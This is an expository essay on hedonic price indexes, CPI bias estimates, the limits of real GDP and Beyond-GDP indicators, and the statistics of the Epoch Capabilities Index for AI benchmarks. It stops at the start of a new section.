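The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses a time-dummy regression for desktop chips that includes a performance benchmark from PassMark. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) tests this kind of index on chips whose prices never change while they are on sale. Such chips are common. In 2017 Intel replaced a $182 processor that ran at 2.7 gigahertz with a 3.0 gigahertz processor at the same price. For the last quarter of 2017, the matched-model index showed no change, while four hedonic formulas showed falls of 1.7 to 2.1 percent.

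Adams and Sawyer then simulated many small samples with the same pattern of entry and exit. The simple time-dummy index has fewer coefficients to estimate than the other three hedonic formulas, so it had the smallest typical error, even when they treated another formula's result as the true value. That error was still about 1.1 percentage points, compared with a price fall of about 1.6 percent.

These results also suggest a much slower fall than Byrne and colleagues found. The largest fall in the four quarters that Adams and Sawyer examined was about 4 percent, in the last quarter of 2012. Even a year of such quarters would lower prices by only about 15 percent, and many quarters had little or no turnover of models. One difference is that Adams and Sawyer's regression includes cores, threads and cache alongside the benchmark. Since a benchmark score largely results from those features, the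 regression cannot easily separate its effect on price from theirs, and for late 2017 it gave the PassMark score a small negative value.

### What the price of a characteristic means

A hedonic coefficient usually doesn't measure what buyers think a characteristic is worth, as Sherwin Rosen explained in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974). In a competitive market with many varieties, each buyer picks the variety at which one more unit of a characteristic is worth just what it costs, and each seller picks the one at which making one more unit costs just what it earns. The hedonic schedule is made up of the points where these choices match. If a computer with more memory costs $100 extra, a video editor who buys it might have been willing to pay $400 extra, and an office worker who doesn't buy it might have been willing to pay only $20. The schedule would show buyers' tastes if all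 buyers were alike, or sellers' costs if all sellers were alike, but normally it shows neither.

Pakes adds that new products often earn large mark-ups because their makers must recover development costs. Mark-ups also depend on competition, so a new fast chip can lower the mark-up on last year's fastest computers and change the price of speed even if tastes and costs stay the same. The coefficients may therefore move from year to year and even have the "wrong" sign. Pakes's tests nearly always rejected the assumption that they stayed constant, especially once the Pentium II arrived. His time-dummy index, which holds them constant, smoothed out differences between years that his other indices showed clearly. Gorajek defends the time-dummy method and considers the influential criticisms of it, including Pakes's, flawed.

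Unstable coefficients matter less if a statistician needs only the predicted price of a whole computer. Fast computers usually also have more memory and storage, so a regression can predict their prices well without separating the effect of each feature. Explicit adjustment, however, requires an estimate of each feature's effect. When Pakes used unrestricted coefficients to imitate the Bureau of Labor Statistics' adjustments, the indices ranged from plus to minus a thousand percent or more. He concluded that this was why the Bureau constrained its regressions.

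A hedonic index can provide information about welfare even though it doesn't reveal anyone's tastes. Suppose someone paid $1,000 for a computer last year, and the regression predicts that one with the same characteristics now costs $830. By the reasoning Konüs applied to baskets of goods, the cost of being equally well off has fallen by at least $170. Pakes calls the hedonic index an upper bound on the compensation buyers need for the change in prices.

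The bound requires that something close to the old computer is still available, or at least something that every buyer likes as much at a price the statistician can find. It can also be very loose, because it leaves out the gain to someone who would have paid thousands more for a laptop before laptops existed. Shapiro and Aizcorbe (2010) found that richer households paid more for seemingly identical computers, and that price declines were slower when the index controlled for income. A standard index may therefore err in the other direction, overstating how much the cost of living has fallen for a given household.

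### Goods with no earlier price

A regression can price a new combination of old characteristics, but not a product with no close predecessor, such as the first electric lamp or mobile phone. William Nordhaus, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), avoided this problem for lighting by dividing the cost of running candles, oil lamps, gas lamps and electric bulbs by the amount of light they produced. A thousand lumen-hours, roughly the light a 100-watt incandescent bulb gives in 45 minutes, cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992.

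Nordhaus estimated that a conventional index, which follows the prices of fuels and lamps, would have risen three- to fivefold over the same period. It would have overstated the price of light by a factor of about 900 to 1,600, or around 3.6 percent a year. The estimate is convincing for light because a lumen from a bulb is a good substitute for a lumen from a candle, and it even leaves out the bulb's greater safety and convenience. Most goods have no unit like the lumen. Lighting is also an extreme case, and Nordhaus relied much more on guesswork when he tried to extend its lesson to the rest of consumption.

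In the usual theory of new goods, which comes from John Hicks, a good's price before it exists is its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. Its introduction then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one. Suppose people spend $100 on a new product and would buy 2 percent less of it if its price rose by 1 percent. With a straight-line demand curve, sales would reach zero at a price 50 percent higher, and buyers gain the triangle under the curve and above the actual price, ½ × 0.50 × $100 = $25. If they would buy only 1 percent less after the same price rise, the reservation price would be twice the actual one and the gain would be $50.

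Jerry Hausman applied this approach to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (1996). He used 137 weeks of supermarket data from seven American cities to estimate how demand for each brand responded to prices. He put the reservation price at about twice the actual price, and the gain to consumers at about $78 million a year. The estimated gain fell to about $67 million when he allowed for the new brand's effect on the prices of General Mills' other cereals. Hausman concluded that neglecting new brands could make the consumer price index for cereal about 20 to 25 percent too high.

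Timothy Bresnahan disputed Hausman's estimate of how sensitive buyers were to price. Hausman had used a brand's prices in other cities to separate changes in cost from changes in demand, assuming that prices moved together across cities because of shared costs. Bresnahan replied that a national advertising campaign could raise demand in every city at once. Shops might then sell more cereal at higher prices, which would make buyers appear less sensitive to price than they are and exaggerate the new brand's value. Hausman rejected this criticism. But the data contained no weeks when the cereal was priced so high that nobody bought it, so he had to estimate its reservation price by extending the demand curve far beyond actual prices. His argument that new varieties have some value is persuasive, but his figure for this one seems to depend heavily on his assumptions.

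### The Boskin estimate

In 1996 a commission of five economists, appointed by the US Senate Finance Committee and chaired by Michael Boskin, tried to add up such errors for the whole consumer price index. The commission concluded in *Toward a More Accurate Measure of the Cost of Living* that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It attributed 0.6 points to quality change and new products, 0.4 to people switching between goods and 0.1 to people switching to cheaper shops.

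The 0.6 figure was partly a judgement. The commission had studies of some goods, but little more than introspection for others. For example, it asked how much extra shoppers would pay for the variety of a modern supermarket over that of one thirty years earlier, and suggested 20 percent for fruit and vegetables and 10 percent for most other food at home. Brent Moulton and Karin Moses of the Bureau of Labor Statistics pointed out in 1997 that the index already attributed much of the price difference between old and replacement items to quality. Other critics thought the commission had looked harder for improvements than for deterioration.

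Dean Baker, another critic, found the estimate's implications for the past implausible. If the index had overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year since 1960, real incomes in 1960 would have been about a third lower than the official figures showed. This is a useful check, but it is weak evidence about the 1990s alone, because the bias may have varied from decade to decade.

Later estimates were somewhat lower. David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd of the Federal Reserve put the total at about 0.9 points in 2003, including 0.37 for quality and new products. Moulton estimated about 0.85 in 2018. By then the Bureau had improved how it handled people switching between similar goods, so the commission could still have been right about 1996. The direction of the bias is better established than its size, because no later study directly measured quality across everything households buy.

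### Adjusting thousands of products

Quality adjustment has always required someone to choose and record the characteristics that matter. If new computers also have longer battery life and the regression leaves it out, the extra money buyers pay for it will appear in the period effect as inflation. Timothy Erickson and Pakes proposed a remedy in 2011. If a product costs more than its recorded characteristics predict, it probably has something else that buyers like. Their method therefore takes the error from a regression that predicts price levels and uses it as an additional characteristic in a regression that predicts price changes.

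Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, applied this method to shops' sales records for food and for memory cards, headphones, coffee makers, boys' jeans and work shoes. They had detailed lists of features for the non-food goods but only abbreviated descriptions for food, which they converted into numbers so that neural networks could predict prices from them. Because the records include quantities, they could also use up-to-date spending weights. Their hedonic Törnqvist indices rose 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points a year more slowly than traditional Laspeyres indices, with especially large gaps for consumer technology. These gaps reflect both quality adjustment and people switching to cheaper goods, so they are not comparable with the Boskin commission's 0.6 points.

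Ehrlich and colleagues also tested indices that infer quality from market shares, using a model of demand instead of product features. One of them, which allows products to become more or less appealing over time, ran 3.2 to 12.4 points a year below the Laspeyres index. It was very sensitive to how long a product had to be on sale before it counted as established. The hedonic indices were robust to small changes in method.

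However, Adams and Sawyer point out that the two stages of the Erickson–Pakes remedy cancel out exactly if products keep the same price for as long as they are on sale. The remedy therefore cannot correct for omitted characteristics in the microprocessor market, where quality adjustment matters so much.

Better quality adjustment does not always lower measured inflation. In *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to turn the descriptions and photographs of clothes on Amazon into about 2,000 numbers each, and predicted prices from them. In the paper's January 2026 version, the models explain 80 to 90 percent of the price variation among clothes held back for testing. From 2013 to 2017 the matched-model Fisher index fell by 3.1 percent a year, and the hedonic index by only 1.0 percent. Chain drift may account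 for part of the gap, because the preferred hedonic index makes yearly comparisons and so needs fewer links.

Another likely reason is the way shops price fashion. Suppose a coat is introduced at $100, drops to $60 at the end of winter, and is then replaced by an equally good coat at $100. A matched-model index records the markdown but not the return to full price, so it falls by 40 percent every year although coats never become cheaper. With microprocessors, the same method missed price declines that came with new models. The direction of the error depends on whether sellers change prices during a product's life or when they replace it.

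## Real GDP and its critics

Price indices also serve as deflators, so an index that misses quality improvements overstates inflation and understates output growth. Real GDP is also difficult to measure because someone has to decide what counts as output.

### From spending to output

Statisticians do not usually divide the whole of nominal GDP by one deflator. They deflate each kind of spending with its own price index and then combine the results. They subtract imports because households, firms and governments also buy things made abroad. Here are two years in an invented country:

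| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Price relative | Year 2 at year 1 prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption | 700 | 756 | 1.05 | 720 |
| Investment | 200 | 198 | 0.90 | 220 |
| Government purchases | 200 | 210 | 1.05 | 200 |
| Exports | 150 | 160 | 1.00 | 160 |
| Imports (subtracted) | 250 | 270 | 1.00 | 270 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,054 | | 1,030 |

Firms spent 1 percent less on investment, but machines became 10 percent cheaper, so real investment rose by 10 percent. Total output grew by 3.0 percent at year 1 prices and by 2.8 percent at year 2 prices, and the Fisher formula gives 2.9 percent. Dividing the growth factor for nominal GDP by the one for real GDP (1.054 / 1.029) shows that the GDP deflator rose by 2.4 percent.

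Government services such as policing have no market price, so statisticians usually value them at what they cost to provide. If a school teaches its pupils better with the same staff, real GDP may not change.

The international rules also set a production boundary, which defines what counts as output. All goods count, even vegetables that a family grows and eats itself, and so does the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Cooking, cleaning and childcare count if someone is hired to do them, but not if household members do them unpaid. The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper. One reason for the rule is that GDP is meant to help explain unemployment and inflation, and if housework were production, almost every adult would count as employed.

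### What a higher figure proves

The British economist John Hicks asked in 1940 what a rise in real income proves about people's welfare. For a single household with stable tastes, the answer depends on what it could afford in each period. The household that bought bread, haircuts and software spent $1,123 in the second year, when its first-year purchases would have cost $890. It could have bought the same things again and had $233 left, so it must have been better off. The household that bought bread and phone calls could not afford the new basket in the first period or the old one in the second, so its purchases don't show which basket it preferred.

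Even in the first case, the purchases only rank the two years. The household's purchases grew by 26 percent at the new prices and 43 percent at the old ones, but neither figure measures how much better off it was. Someone whose utility is √(loaves × calls) makes the same choices as someone whose utility is loaves × calls, but if both get twice as much of everything, the first person's utility doubles and the second's quadruples. A growth rate can still have a definite meaning, for example that the household is as well off as if it had 34 percent more of everything it used to buy. But that measures the gain in goods, not utility, and it requires an assumption about tastes that two years of purchases cannot confirm.

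Hicks extended the test to whole countries. If a country's new output is worth more than its old output at the new prices, then no way of sharing out the old output could have made everyone as well off as they are now. Paul Samuelson showed in *Evaluation of Real National Income* (1950) that this result is weaker than it seems because it depends on the current distribution of income. Suppose a country produces less bread and much more wine. If wine drinkers have most of the money, wine is expensive and national income rises. If bread eaters had most of the money, bread would be expensive and the same change might count as a fall. Prices and quantities from two dates are not enough to determine which output is better for every possible distribution of income.

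In *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (1976), Martin Weitzman found a closer link between national product and welfare. He used net product, which is consumption plus investment beyond what is needed to replace worn-out capital. Suppose net product is 100, of which the country consumes 80 and invests 20 at a return of 5 percent. The investment adds 1 to the next year's product. If the country keeps saving a fifth of its income, consumption grows by 1 percent a year, and its present value is 80 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 2,000. Consuming 100 every year forever would have a present value of 100 / 0.05, which is also 2,000. Net product therefore equals the constant annual consumption that has the same present value as the country's actual consumption over time.

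Weitzman's theorem gives the level of net product a meaning, but only under strong assumptions. Welfare must be proportional to consumption, the interest rate must be constant, and markets must be competitive. Technology can improve only through investment that the accounts record, and the accounts must include every kind of capital, including oil in the ground. The theorem doesn't apply to GDP, which isn't a net product because it doesn't subtract wear or depletion.

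### GDP is not welfare

Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official US estimates of national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above" (quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, 2026). The words "as defined above" limit his warning to a particular definition of national income.

In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to shift their emphasis from production to people's well-being and its sustainability. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, makes the same case with newer examples. In Northern America, GDP per person grew strongly from 2000 to 2020, but healthy life expectancy stagnated from the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic.

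GDP and welfare are different things, but how much they differ is an open question. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) tries to measure the difference. It considers someone about to live the life of a random person in a given country, without knowing how rich that person would be or when they would die. Its welfare measure is the proportion by which American consumption would have to change to make a random American life equally attractive. This measure combines consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality.

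Inequality lowers average utility because they assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person. If the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, average utility is the same as if everyone consumed exp(−0.6²/2), or 84 percent, of average consumption.

Across countries, the correlation between this measure and GDP per person was about 0.98, but the median gap between the two was about 35 percent among the 13 countries with detailed data. France had 67 percent of American income per person but about 92 percent of American welfare, because the French lived longer, worked less and were more equal. The correlation is high despite such gaps because some countries are fifty times richer than others, so a 35 percent gap rarely changes their order.

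The correlation is a good reason to use GDP to tell rich countries from poor ones, but a much weaker reason to use it to compare France with the United States, or one year with the next. Part of the correlation also arises because consumption is a large part of both measures. Jones and Klenow add in their appendix that they calculate their index as if a country's current death rates and leisure will persist, much as life expectancy is calculated from current death rates, so the index works poorly in periods of change.

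### Housework, nature and free services

A second criticism is that GDP deliberately leaves out valuable things, such as unpaid housework. Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that counting it would have raised GDP by about a quarter in 2010 and by well over a third in 1965. Leaving it out also overstates growth, because as more women took paid jobs, some of the measured growth was work that had previously been unpaid and so uncounted. With housework included, GDP would have grown about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly.

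When a company fells a forest, GDP includes the value of the timber but doesn't subtract the lost trees. A country can then report growth while using up natural resources it needs for later growth.

GDP leaves out free digital services for a different reason. Index weights come from spending, so a service with a price of zero has no weight, however much people use it. Facebook's advertising income does count, but mostly as a cost to the companies that advertise.

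Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers valued such services by offering people money to give up Facebook for a month, and they sometimes enforced the agreement. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis, Diewert and others used Hausman's method for the new cereal, treating Facebook's arrival as a fall in its price from the reservation price to zero. They estimated that counting the gain would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. That is small compared with typical growth of about 2 percent, but large for a single product.

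The amount a person would want for giving up a service can differ from what society gains from it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American college students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month while everyone else stayed. The same students would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. The first figure alone would make TikTok look like a benefit, although most of its value to each user came from others being on it.

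The usual response to these omissions is to estimate the missing items in separate accounts alongside GDP. These accounts help only if people look at them, but keeping them separate seems right because the estimates depend heavily on method, and adding them to GDP would make it harder to use for questions about taxes, debt or unemployment.

### Ireland in 2015

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that real GDP had grown by about 26 percent in 2015. Employment had risen by only a few percent. Most of the extra output came from a few multinational companies that had moved patents and other intellectual property into Irish subsidiaries.

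Suppose an Irish subsidiary owns the design of a phone, pays a Chinese factory $200 to assemble it and sells it abroad for $500. The phone never enters Ireland, but Irish GDP rises by $300. If the parent company had kept the design in another country, the $300 would have counted toward that country's GDP instead. Both results follow the accounting rules, and neither involves an error in a price index.

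Gross national income leaves out profits that belong to foreigners, but this removes only part of the distortion in Ireland's figures. It still includes the depreciation of patents moved to Ireland, which can be enormous. In 2017 Ireland's statistics office therefore began to publish modified gross national income, called GNI*, which also leaves out the depreciation of relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft, and the profits of companies that have merely moved their headquarters to Ireland. For 2016, GDP was €276 billion and GNI* was €189 billion. Public debt was 73 percent of GDP and 106 percent of GNI*.

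The modification works well for Ireland, where a handful of companies caused most of the trouble and the statisticians knew which ones. The problem extends beyond Ireland. The Expert Group notes that production inputs may be counted in one country while multinationals book the revenue in another.

### A total in units that keep changing

Blair Fix, Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler make a more radical criticism in *Real GDP: The Flawed Metric at the Heart of Macroeconomics* (2019). They argue that economists add up unlike goods by using prices as a unit, but relative prices keep changing, so the total depends on which year's prices the economist picks. In their view, real GDP has no underlying quantity to measure. Joan Robinson raised the same objection to the quantity of capital, and they extend it to output as a whole.

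The best defence of real GDP is chaining, which values an extra computer relative to an extra loaf separately for each year. This avoids applying one year's prices to every period, although the result can still depend on the path that prices and quantities took between two dates.

Fix and his co-authors are right that "the amount of output" does not exist in the way that the weight of a shipment does, but growth rates can still be meaningful. In the invented country, growth was between 2.8 and 3.0 percent whichever year's prices one used, and either figure would be good enough for a government planning next year's budget. The criticism is much stronger for comparisons over a century, because little of what people buy today had a price a hundred years ago.

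Fix has suggested measuring the size of an economy by its energy use instead. Energy at least has a physical unit, but adding up different kinds of energy still requires choosing weights. A joule of electricity can do things that a joule of heat from burning wood can't, so somebody has to decide whether to count them equally.

### Can a smooth curve hide a revolution?

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, because goods whose prices collapse lose their weight in the calculation. He notes that US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, yet the laptop, smartphone and internet connection on his desk would have cost many times an average income then, if anyone could have supplied them at all.

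In his example, people consume 3 units each of apples and brass, at $1 per unit. The price of brass then falls to $0.10, and they consume 15 units of brass and still 3 of apples. Output triples at the old prices but rises only 36 percent at the new ones. Wentworth's *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024) makes the same point about electronics, which account for practically all growth since 1984 at 1984 prices but almost none for much of that period at 2024 prices.

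Wentworth thinks the smooth growth of real GDP is almost no evidence that AI progress will be smooth, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect that. He argues that even after a massive jump in AI, real GDP would be calculated at the prices that followed the jump.

Official US figures use chaining, however, as he acknowledges. He thinks the lesson is similar over long periods. To check, suppose that each tenfold fall in the price of brass raises its consumption fivefold, as in his example, and that apples never change. If the price falls gradually, the Divisia integral gives the chained result:

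| Total fall in the price of brass | Output at the original prices | Chained output | Output at the latest prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 3 times | 1.95 times | 1.36 times |
| 1,000-fold | 63 times | 3.8 times | 1.12 times |
| 1 trillion-fold | 122 million times | 5.0 times | 1.0002 times |

Wentworth estimates that the price of a transistor has fallen roughly a trillionfold since 1960, a figure he thinks is conservative. If output is valued at the latest prices, the brass revolution disappears, as he says. The chained index records it, but most of the growth comes early. The first thousandfold fall in price multiplies output by 3.8, and the remaining billionfold fall multiplies it by only 1.3. Technology could keep improving at the same pace while the growth curve flattened.

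This happens because spending on brass halves with every tenfold fall in price. If consumption had risen tenfold each time, brass would have kept half of all spending and continued adding to growth at the same rate forever. So whether chained GDP hides a revolution depends on how spending changes as prices fall, which we can look up. Whelan's figures show that information-processing equipment took a growing share of American equipment spending between 1970 and 1998, so Wentworth's claim that the curve reflects almost nothing about electronics is too strong for that period.

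In the comments on Wentworth's post, Ege Erdil argued that real GDP is right to give less weight to cheap goods, because it weights each change by its value to buyers at the time. With the tastes that produce the table, someone with 3 apples and unlimited free brass is exactly as well off as someone with 15 apples and 15 units of brass. Fivefold growth is therefore correct, because apples now limit how well off people are. Erdil added that a huge fall in cost need not matter much. For example, wine made in 2058 can't be bought at any price before that year, but people won't consider it remarkable when it becomes available.

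Wentworth answered that he was asking whether a smooth GDP curve is evidence of smooth technological progress, not using GDP to measure welfare. The table partly supports him on that question, but it does not support his claim about a sudden jump. If brass became ten times cheaper within one year, the Fisher link for that year would be √(3 × 1.36), or 2.02. Growth of 102 percent would be easy to see, and later price changes would not remove it from a chained series.

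A jump could still not show up in the chained figures if people spent little on the affected goods both before and after it. Another reader of the post imagined a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. The pill would add a great deal to GDP if it were expensive at first and gradually got cheaper, but very little if it were almost free from the start. In the second case, measured output might even fall as the health care industry shrank. Official statisticians normally leave out the gain from the fall between the reservation price and the pill's first market price.

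### Why governments keep it

The newest international rules for national accounts answer some of the criticisms. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 System of National Accounts in March 2025. The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) describes it as covering globalisation and digitalisation and strengthening the links to measures of well-being and sustainability. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024), in its recommendations for the new rules, called growth in net domestic product the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", for use alongside GDP. This preference for net domestic product brings official practice nearer to Weitzman's theorem, particularly because the new rules treat the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production.

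The rules also count data as a produced asset, as the United Nations explains. If a company spends money collecting data for its own long-term use, that spending will count as investment and raise GDP, rather than being treated as a running cost as before. Countries aim to apply the rules by about 2030. The Expert Group expects many of them to find this hard, and says headline GDP will still leave out much of the value of free digital services.

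In *The Measure of Progress* (2025), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues that a framework designed in the 1940s no longer fits an economy of services, software and free products. She proposes paying more attention to how people use their time and to a country's whole wealth, including nature and skills. Her proposals would address GDP's omissions better than new rules for GDP can, but they need values for things that nobody trades, and those values are as disputed as the value of Facebook.

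The UN Secretary-General appointed the Expert Group in May 2025 to propose indicators that complement GDP. A year later the group proposed 31, nearly half from the existing Sustainable Development Goals. They range from household income and healthy life expectancy to loneliness and the state of ecosystems. Readers can't tell from a list alone whether a country is better off when one indicator rises and another falls, so the group also wanted a headline figure, but its members could not agree on one.

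The group published two illustrations instead. The first raises or lowers household income per person according to how unequal the country is. The second also lowers it when health, the environment or other conditions fall short of a benchmark. Both need weights, and the group's account of how to obtain them would apply to almost any composite index. Statistical methods such as factor analysis derive weights from the data but leave the value judgements implicit. Equal weights, as in the UN's Human Development Index, are clear but essentially arbitrary. Experts can choose the weights, but the result depends on which experts one asks. Weights based on what people value have the best justification but are the hardest to estimate.

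Governments also disagree about headline numbers. According to the United Nations (2026), some want none, some want several and some want a single composite. In November 2026, Spain and Malaysia resumed the talks, which are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. The Stiglitz commission had argued against combining everything into one number, saying that a driver has no use for a dial that merges the car's speed with the fuel left.

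Bizikova and Adhikari, reviewing reactions to the Expert Group's proposals, report that several writers attribute GDP's survival to its simplicity. GDP has also survived because it is quick. Most rich countries publish it every quarter, while the Expert Group found that several of its own indicators arrive two to four years late. A finance ministry that wants to know whether a recession has started, or how much tax to expect, can't wait that long, and for those purposes it doesn't matter much that GDP leaves out housework.

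Governments therefore use other figures alongside GDP for some decisions. Britain tracks 59 indicators of well-being, and Mexico has matched 21 of the Expert Group's 31 indicators to its own data. Ireland still publishes GDP, which the European Union's debt and deficit rules require. But its finance ministry also compares the national debt with GNI*, because foreign companies' patents will not help repay it.

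## Joining AI benchmarks into one scale

The UN Expert Group could not agree on a single figure for how well a country is doing, but several organisations already publish one for how capable an AI model is. They too have to decide how much each component counts. Epoch AI uses a statistical fit to set the weights in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while a rival index uses weights chosen by its compilers.

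### One curve per benchmark

The ECI is a capability scale, a single scale on which both models and benchmarks have a position. Ho and colleagues give each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above it 88 percent. If the slope is 2, one unit is enough for 88 percent. A steep slope means the questions are about equally hard, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

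Ho and colleagues chose this curve because they expected scores to rise roughly in a straight line with capability, except where a test is too easy or too hard for a model. The curve fits less well at the ends, because guessing at questions with four options earns 25 percent rather than 0, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100.

Epoch AI produced some of the 1,324 scores itself and collected the rest. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimise the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values, because without it a model with perfect scores on all its tests would have infinite capability.

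The scores alone cannot determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Expected scores depend on the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so they stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty. They also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, that leaves 253 numbers to estimate, and there are about five scores per number.

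For the published index, Epoch AI uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Here are some of the 2025 estimates beside Epoch AI's figures from an early edition of the index:

| Model | Capability in the 2025 paper | Expected WinoGrande score | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 80% | 119.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 86% | 130.0 |
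| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 91% | 140.7 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 149.6 |

One unit on the paper's scale is worth roughly 23 ECI points. GPT-5 scores 66 percent higher than GPT-4 on the paper's scale and 19 percent higher on the ECI. Because the percentage depends on the scale, neither figure is meaningful. Whether differences between scores are meaningful is a separate question.

The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. A model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. Nobody sets the benchmarks' difficulties by hand. Epoch AI leaves out tests that aren't scored between 0 and 1, such as leaderboards where people vote for the better of two answers.

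### What one number misses

Ho and colleagues admit that their method assumes a single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". They used one anyway because researchers had hardly tested ways of joining benchmarks, and they wanted to know whether the simplest version would be informative. The method works fairly well, explaining on average 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 percent on those with more than 40.

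Some of the errors vary by developer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's finding that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in scores. The first roughly matches Ho and colleagues' capability number. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

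Models with the same ECI can differ widely in mathematics. In Epoch AI's early table, OpenAI's o3-mini and one setting of Claude Opus 4.1 both have an ECI of 138.6, but on a set of competition mathematics problems o3-mini scored 64 percent and Claude 40 percent. A model with a higher ECI can also score lower. On FrontierMath, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ECI of 146.2 scored 10 percent, while o4-mini, with an ECI of 141.9, scored 19 percent, so someone choosing between them for mathematics by ECI would have picked the weaker model.

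Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because the ECI aims to measure a broad ability rather than specific skills. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. The comparison is reasonable, since IQ tests also rely on people who do well on one kind of problem tending to do well on others. But an IQ score gives a person's position in a population, with 130 about two standard deviations above the average, while an ECI of 130 only means that a model did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

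### Two models with no test in common

The method can compare models that were never run on the same test. Suppose test A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 by convention, and test B also has a slope of 1. Model X has a score only on A, Z has one only on B, and Y has scores on both.

| Score | What it implies |
| --- | --- |
| X scores 50% on A | X is level with A, so its capability is 0 |
| Y scores 88% on A | Y is 2 units above A, so its capability is 2 |
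| Y scores 27% on B | Y is 1 unit below B, so B's difficulty is 3 |
| Z scores 73% on B | Z is 1 unit above B, so its capability is 4 |

Z is therefore about 4 units above X. If B's slope is 2 instead of 1, the same scores put Y half a unit below B and Z half a unit above it. B's difficulty is then 2.5, and Z is about 3 units above X.

To find out which slope is right, we need another model that took both tests. Suppose W scores 73 percent on A, which gives it a capability of 1. W should then score about 12 percent on B if B's slope is 1 and about 5 percent if it is 2. If B has 100 questions, a difference of about seven correct answers from W determines whether we place Z 4 or 3 units above X, and chance alone could easily change W's score by three answers.

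Estimates can also be wrong if the model that connects the tests was trained for one of them. Suppose Y's developer trained it on questions like those in A, and Y would have scored 73 percent on A without that training. Y's general capability is then 1 instead of 2. With a slope of 1, B's difficulty falls from 3 to 2 and Z's capability from 4 to 3. Training Y for A would therefore have raised Z's estimated capability by one unit, even though Z never took A.

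### How this differs from a chained index

Test A is an anchor benchmark for X and Y, meaning that both the older model (X) and the newer one (Y) were tested on it. When a new test replaces an old one, models tested on both link the two, as overlapping products do in a price index. Either comparison fails if nothing overlaps, and it can be wrong if the overlap is unusual. For example, Intel's old chips stayed on sale at prices that no longer reflected their quality. Similarly, Y's score on A might not reflect its general capability.

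The fit, however, uses every score at once instead of moving from one model to the next in order of release. It therefore resembles GEKS, the method that compares all periods together, more than a chain. Because each model has a single capability value, the gap from X to Z always equals the gap from X to Y plus the gap from Y to Z. The index therefore passes the circularity test and can't drift as the index of weekly toilet paper prices did. Two models with identical scores on the same tests get the same capability value, regardless of which models were released between them.

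As with GEKS, the disadvantage is that new data can change old results. Epoch AI says a model's value may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed. The early edition, which used 39 benchmarks, put o1 at about 140.7, but Epoch AI's later analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at 142.3. GPT-5 was at 150 in both, so the measured gap shrank from about 9.3 points to 7.7.

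Ho and colleagues describe one likely source of revisions. When a benchmark is new, nearly every model scores close to zero on it, where the curve is almost flat, and the fit tends to overestimate its difficulty. Scores from better models later allow a more accurate estimate. As with the chained consumer price index, anyone who writes an ECI threshold into a contract or law would have to specify which edition counts.

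### Weights that nobody sets

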